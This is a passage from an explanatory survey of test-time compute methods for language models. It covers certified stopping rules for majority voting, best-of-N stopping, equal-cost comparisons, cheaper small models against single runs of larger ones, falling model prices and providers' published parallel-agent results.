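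According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the earlier Martingale Majority Certificate (2025) sets a stricter condition than CITE. It requires an answer to have more than half of the total probability, while CITE requires only that the answer be the most common. In one of Ota and colleagues' simulations, designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified an answer in 93% of runs within 512 responses and needed about 234 on average. The Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 responses. On ER-REASON, a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, CITE needed about 12 responses on average with Qwen3-30B, because the model's answers were highly concentrated.

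Other guarantees require far more responses. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule with a certified mode and a practical mode. If the shares of the two most common answers differ by 0.4, the certified mode needs roughly 1,600 responses to establish that the gap exceeds 0.1. The practical mode, which has no such guarantee, settled simulated questions with the same gap after about 39 responses. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another guaranteed rule, PPR-1v1, as potentially too conservative for practical budgets.

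### What a guarantee covers

All these tests assess which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is correct. On one AIME 2025 problem, the correct answer was 735, but GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning both gave 147 most often. Neither gave 735 at all, in 85 and 160 responses respectively. With enough responses, a test could certify 147 as the most common answer for either model or for any mixture of the two. The clinical errors described earlier, on which nearly all responses agreed, would pass such a test after few responses.

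The guarantee is more useful for judging consistency. If a procedure returns the model's most likely answer with probability at least 95%, two independent runs will agree at least 90% of the time (0.95²). This holds only if the model, prompt and settings stay the same.

Stopping earlier can help when the modal answer is wrong, because a vote among only a few samples may return a different answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests on CommonsenseQA, the modal answer was correct on 87.6% of questions, and one of the top two answers was correct on 93.3%. Early stopping makes the second answer more likely to win, but this also happens on questions where the modal answer is right.

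### Declining to answer

BARS can decline to answer a question if the leading answers are still close when the response budget runs out. Liu and colleagues compared it with other rules on 80 questions from each benchmark, giving every rule the same 16 Qwen2.5-7B responses per question. Accuracy is in percent.

| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | Average responses | MATH accuracy | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
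| Vote over 8 | 88.8 | 8.0 | 70.0 | 8.0 |
| Vote over 16 | 88.8 | 16.0 | 73.8 | 16.0 |
| Unanimous batch of two | 88.8 | 2.8 | 70.0 | 3.7 |
| Unanimous batch of three | 88.8 | 4.3 | 73.8 | 6.0 |
| Majority certificate | 88.8 | 15.8 | 73.8 | 15.8 |
| BARS, answered questions only | 93.8 | 6.2 | 82.5 | 7.8 |

BARS declined 19% of the GSM8K questions and half of the MATH questions. Its higher accuracy comes entirely from leaving these out. On MATH it was right on 33 of the 40 questions it answered, and a vote over all 16 responses would have been right on 26 of the 40 it declined. That totals 59 of 80, the same as the full vote. Declining is useful if a person or a stronger model can take over those questions. A system that must answer everything would do better with unanimous batches of three, which matched the full vote on both benchmarks and used fewer responses than BARS. Each question is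 worth 1.25 percentage points, so the smaller differences in accuracy mean little.

### Stopping rules for best-of-N

With a pass-or-fail verifier, best-of-N can stop at the first candidate that passes and return it, as the system that Stroebl and colleagues studied does. This gives the same accuracy as generating all N candidates and choosing at random among those that pass. In the earlier example of an imperfect verifier, stopping early keeps the 48% accuracy of 16 candidates but generates only 5.3 on average. However, it prevents a vote among several passing candidates.

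Komiyama and colleagues estimated how many responses GPT-OSS-20B would need on AIME 2025 if a perfect verifier stopped sampling at the first correct one. With a limit of five responses per problem, it would need about 1.6 on average and solve at least 90% of the problems. A vote over five responses solved 85.4%.

With graded scores, the system can stop when the expected improvement from another candidate is worth less than its cost. If scores follow a known normal distribution, this means accepting the first candidate above a fixed threshold. With a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, the system samples 6.3 candidates on average, and the one it accepts has an expected score 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.27 for the best of a fixed six. This advantage depends on knowing the distribution for each prompt, because a threshold that suits an easy prompt might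 never be reached on a hard one.

### Waiting time and batches

The responses in a fixed vote can all be generated in parallel, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but a rule that checks after every response has to generate them one at a time. If each response takes a minute, Adaptive-Consistency's average of ten responses with GPT-3.5 would take ten minutes, while 40 parallel responses might take little more than one minute. Sequential sampling therefore suits overnight jobs better than conversations.

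Sampling in batches takes fewer rounds than sampling one response at a time but can produce unnecessary responses. Batches of five reduce the longest possible wait for 40 responses from 40 rounds to eight. Batches of 4, 8, 16 and 12 reduce it to four rounds, and the first batch is just large enough for the Beta rule to settle an easy question. Under this second schedule, a question that needs five responses would receive 12. Tests such as CITE remain valid if the system checks only after each batch.

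Making each response more informative can also save time. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between solutions in words and computer programs, and treats agreement between the two as strong evidence. It also runs the Beta rule, in case one answer dominates without such agreement.

A system could also start many responses at once and cancel the unfinished ones when the first few agree. Short responses finish first, so the early votes are not a random sample of the model's answers, and the guarantees above no longer apply. The early votes may be more accurate than a random sample, though, since correct responses tend to be shorter.

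Stopping rules also create a billing problem if the provider runs them. *Strategic Self-Consistency* notes that a faithful provider generates exactly as many responses as the rule prescribes. A provider that charges for every response would earn more by continuing, and a customer who sees only the final answer could not tell that it had.

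## Comparisons at equal cost and results from deployed systems

Most of the experiments above compare methods at the same number of candidates, N, but the costs of those methods can still differ greatly. In the pricing example near the beginning, eight candidates and a generative aggregator cost as much as ten and a half responses. Comparing at equal N can also favour the plain vote. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared eight independent responses with a chain of eight, in which the model read its earlier work and answered again. The independent responses did better on AIME 2025 and on programming problems, but they also used more computation. The models produced far fewer thinking tokens when the prompt contained earlier solutions, averaging under 2,000 in the longest chains. A revision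 therefore seems to help less than a fresh response, though it may also be cheaper.

### Five kinds of budget

An equal-cost comparison has to fix some measure of cost, and each measure leaves something out.

| Budget | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Requests to the model | The length of each response |
| Tokens | Text read and written | The higher price of output, and price differences between models |
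| Dollars | Tokens at the provider's prices | Future price changes |
| Operations | Arithmetic, roughly 2 × parameters × tokens written | Time spent moving data in memory |
| Waiting time | Time until the answer arrives | The number of processors at work |

In their 2024 study of reasoning strategies, Wang and colleagues recommended counting tokens, partly because many providers then charged the same for input and output. Output tokens now cost about five times as much as input tokens, so a plain token count overstates the relative cost of methods that use mostly input tokens.

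Which method ranks higher can depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with longer reasoning for a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the responses ran in parallel.

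Comparisons at equal cost also depend on whether the budget includes the aggregator's calls. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier controlled studies that used separate calls to select an answer. Only two counted those calls against the budget.

### Elaborate strategies against a plain vote

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether complicated strategies beat self-consistency on the same budget. The strategies included debate among copies of one model, and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and retries. They allowed about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, enough for six debaters over three rounds, or for ten attempts and nine reflections. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models on five sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

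At equal budgets, the plain vote generally did better on four of the sets and about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA. Reflexion did worst. The first round of a six-way debate is identical to a vote over six responses, so the two methods start with the same results. In the second round, debate gains less than the vote does from fresh responses. Each round of debate also costs more than the last, because each debater's prompt includes the others' responses.

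The answers also became less varied from round to round, so a debate could settle on a shared mistake. Gu and colleagues found the same problem in chains of revisions. The average similarity between programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.88 when the model wrote them independently and 0.96 when it wrote them in a chain. On the AIME problem described earlier, whose correct answer is 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, with almost the same working. Long prompts were not the cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not change the accuracy of independent responses.

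The main exception in the 2024 study was Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes partial solutions, judges them and continues the promising ones. The researchers tested it on the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, it beat voting by a wide margin even at equal cost, because voting's results stopped improving early, but with GPT-3.5 it did much worse than voting. So a strategy that relies on the model's own judgement can be worth its cost for one model and not for another.

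### A small model sampled often or a large model sampled once

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer should train a larger model or spend the same computation on more sampling from a smaller one. A model with M times as many parameters takes M times as many operations both to train and to run. If the developer keeps the small model and spends all the savings on sampling, then for each response from the large model, the small one can write

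M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

responses of the same length. R is the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it learned from in training. The 3 appears because training takes about six operations per parameter and token, and writing about two.

The large model in the study was about 14 times the size of the small one, a version of Google's PaLM 2. The formula then gives these allowances:

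| R | Responses from the small model per large-model response |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The small model often did better on easy and medium MATH benchmark problems, or when R was low, while the large model usually did better on the hardest problems and when R was high. At low R, most of the allowance comes from the saving on training. A customer choosing between two existing models saves nothing on training, so the allowance is just the ratio of their running costs, about 14 here.

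The comparison also favoured the small model because the large model answered only once, and because the researchers chose the small model's best mix of revisions, search and independent responses for each of five difficulty levels. These mixes matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation, but that figure excludes the 2,048 responses per question that the researchers used to estimate difficulty.

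*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated sampling from two versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. One response from the larger version takes about as many operations as five from the smaller. On MATH-500, the smaller version was more accurate at equal computation until it had written about 128 solutions, which take as much computation as about 26 from the larger one. Beyond that, the smaller version's accuracy levelled off and the larger version became more accurate. With a tree search guided by a reward model, the smaller version achieved accuracy similar to the larger one's with half the operations.

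Operation counts can make small models look better than they are in practice. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that much of these models' apparent advantage in best-of-N sampling disappears once memory access is also counted.

A reduced model can also need so many attempts that its smaller size is no longer an advantage. When Song and Zheng removed 80% of the experts from Qwen3.6, its responses became about 10% shorter, but it needed about 60 times as many tokens as the original to reach the same coverage. Removing half the experts raised the number of tokens needed by only 12%.

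#### A comparison in dollars from 2026

Yang and colleagues compared five cheap reasoning models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each task once. They counted the cost of every call, including those that selected or criticised answers. The table gives results for two of the cheap models on 60 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems. With two candidates, the system chose by vote in mathematics and by the example tests in programming. With three, the same model read all three and chose one.

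| Model and method | Mathematics (%) | Cost per problem | Programming (%) | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, one response | 95.0 | $0.103 | 93.0 | $0.028 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one response | 76.7 | $0.051 | 99.0 | $0.013 |
| Two candidates | 78.3 | $0.098 | 99.0 | $0.027 |
| Three candidates and a judge | 86.7 | $0.176 | 96.0 | $0.077 |
| One answer, criticised and revised | 80.0 | $0.096 | 98.0 | $0.017 |
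| GPT-OSS-120B, one response | 53.3 | $0.026 | 91.0 | $0.025 |
| Two candidates | 53.3 | $0.052 | 97.0 | $0.052 |
| Three candidates and a judge | 58.3 | $0.096 | 69.0 | $0.081 |

In mathematics, three Flash candidates and a judge cost 70% more than one response from the stronger model, Opus, and solved five fewer problems. Flash's price per output token is about a seventeenth of Opus's, but one Flash answer cost half as much as one Opus answer. If output made up nearly all of the cost, Flash wrote about 42,000 tokens per problem and Opus about 5,000.

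DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. At that rate, three candidates and a judge cost $0.088, and a vote over the same three candidates cost $0.072. Both were then cheaper than Opus, but they solved fewer of the 60 problems: 52 with the judge and 50 with the vote, compared with 57 for Opus.

In programming, the best choice was a single response from Flash. GPT-OSS-120B gained six points from a second candidate, but it then cost four times as much as Flash and was less accurate. Its apparent lead over Opus arose because the test set-up lacked a software library that some of Opus's programs needed. With the library installed, Opus scored 99%.

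The poor programming results with three candidates came mostly from the judging step, which often returned no usable choice. Across the five cheap models, judging produced 376 correct programs in 500 attempts. Submitting the first available candidate when the judge returned no usable choice raised this to 437 at no extra cost. Using the example tests to choose instead produced 453 correct programs, out of 457 cases with a correct candidate, and cost 12% to 49% less. In mathematics, the judge with the same fallback was right 186 times in 292 and a three-way vote was right 182 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The vote cost 12% to 21% less.

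Parallel sampling was harder to apply to tasks in which an AI agent operates apps, because a failed attempt can change the environment. The researchers therefore had each model write several plans and carry out only one. Flash completed 51% of 160 tasks with two plans and 49% without them, while Opus completed 92.5%. Two of the other models often failed before carrying out any plan, so their results provide little evidence about the value of comparing plans.

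Yang and colleagues ran each method only once per task. Flash solved six more mathematics problems with three candidates, but this gain is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap between Flash and Opus on the agent tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

### More responses or longer reasoning

A reasoning model can also spend extra tokens on one longer response. *L1* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model thinks, reports that voting was almost always less accurate than longer reasoning at the same number of tokens, although voting still raised accuracy by more than 10% in some cases.

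*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite. With 16,000 tokens per question, several parallel lines of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than a single line extended by prompting the model to wait and think more. Both results can be right because the methods lengthen reasoning differently. L1 trains a model to use the length it is given, while the second method makes a model continue after it would have stopped. It may be better to use tokens for longer reasoning until the model would have stopped, and for more responses after that.

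The task matters too. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) constructed problems about whether points in a network are connected, for which matching one long chain of reasoning takes exponentially many short ones. Suppose a path has ten two-way forks and a short response can only guess which way to go at each. It finds the path once in 1,024 attempts on average, and every further fork doubles that number. A long response can explore one branch, return and try the other. Voting helps little because nearly all the short responses fail.

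Tasks with many dependent steps show a similar pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on long sequences of simple operations. At each turn, it sampled enough responses without reasoning to match the average token count of the same model with reasoning, then combined them by vote. Voting improved reliability slightly, but less than using a larger model and much less than reasoning.

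*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that progress on harder problems requires more computation on each answer. But longer reasoning does not reliably help agents. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Kapoor and colleagues in which a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

### Buying a newer model

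A team that can afford 16 responses could also wait for a cheaper model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 per question.

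At 13-fold a year, the cost halves about every three months and falls 16-fold in about 13 months. A team that now needs a vote over 16 responses to reach some score could therefore expect to reach it 13 months from now for about what one response costs today. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. At that rate, a 16-fold fall takes about 21 months.

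How fast costs fall also depends on the task. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. Earlier estimates listed in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more. One was about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024 and more than 24-fold on MATH-500. Another ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

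Cost-quality curves in dollars therefore go out of date within months. A newer model can make an older model's whole curve irrelevant, even though the older model still needs the same number of responses for its vote to settle.

Cheaper replacements are rarely better at everything. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model from eleven weeks earlier. Luna costs a fifth as much per token and scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including 7 of the 10 that involve agents or professional work. But on a test of recall from very long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. Kaliaperumal also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 grade-school problems. A vote over four responses solved 62 and a single response solved 58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

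Providers aim their parallel modes at teams that already use the best available model and need higher accuracy before a newer one is released.

### Results that providers publish

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one response, 83% with a vote over 64 responses, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 responses.

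The first step used 63 extra responses to solve another 1.4 problems out of 15, and the second used 936 more to solve another 1.4. The second step also replaced the vote with a scorer, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the larger N. Voting over 1,000 responses might have scored little higher than voting over 64, and the scorer might have done nearly as well with 64 responses as with 1,000. Testing the vote and the scorer at both sizes would have separated the two effects.

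Newer models reach similar scores with far fewer samples. In Komiyama and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B did so on AIME 2025 with five votes per problem.

In July 2026, OpenAI began selling a parallel mode called ultra with its GPT-5.6 models. It runs four agents at once by default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores for the flagship model, Sol, with and without ultra. The last column is calculated from those scores.

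| Benchmark | Sol (%) | Sol Ultra (%) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 88.8 | 91.9 | 28% |
| BrowseComp, web research | 90.4 | 92.2 | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro, software vulnerabilities | 71.2 | 74.3 | 11% |

The agents work on coordinated parts of a task, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as subagents that speed up complex work. These gains are therefore not evidence about four independent candidates. Some of the gain may come from dividing the work and some from comparing results, and the scores do not show how much each contributes.

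Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Developers can build a similar arrangement with a test version of OpenAI's multi-agent interface. Subscribers get ultra in the coding tool Codex on Plus and higher plans, and in ChatGPT Work on Pro and Enterprise plans.

OpenAI claims that parallel agents achieve better scores in less time, but acknowledges that they use more tokens. That is an advantage at equal waiting time, but not necessarily at equal cost. If four agents used four times as many tokens as one, the 3.1-point gain on Terminal-Bench would come at four times the cost. The mid-priced model Terra scored 87.4% on the same benchmark, only 1.4 points below Sol, at half of Sol's token price.

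The published times and costs are also estimates, which OpenAI simulated from the models' behaviour in production. It used its fast service for the times and its regular prices for the costs, so a customer who pays the regular price may wait longer than the charts show. For runs with several agents, the cost covers all of them, but the time is that of the lead agent.

Pro and Enterprise subscribers can choose GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which OpenAI recommends for the highest-quality results on complex tasks. The launch tables have no separate scores for this mode, and OpenAI does not state there whether the mode samples several responses, how many it samples, or how it combines them.
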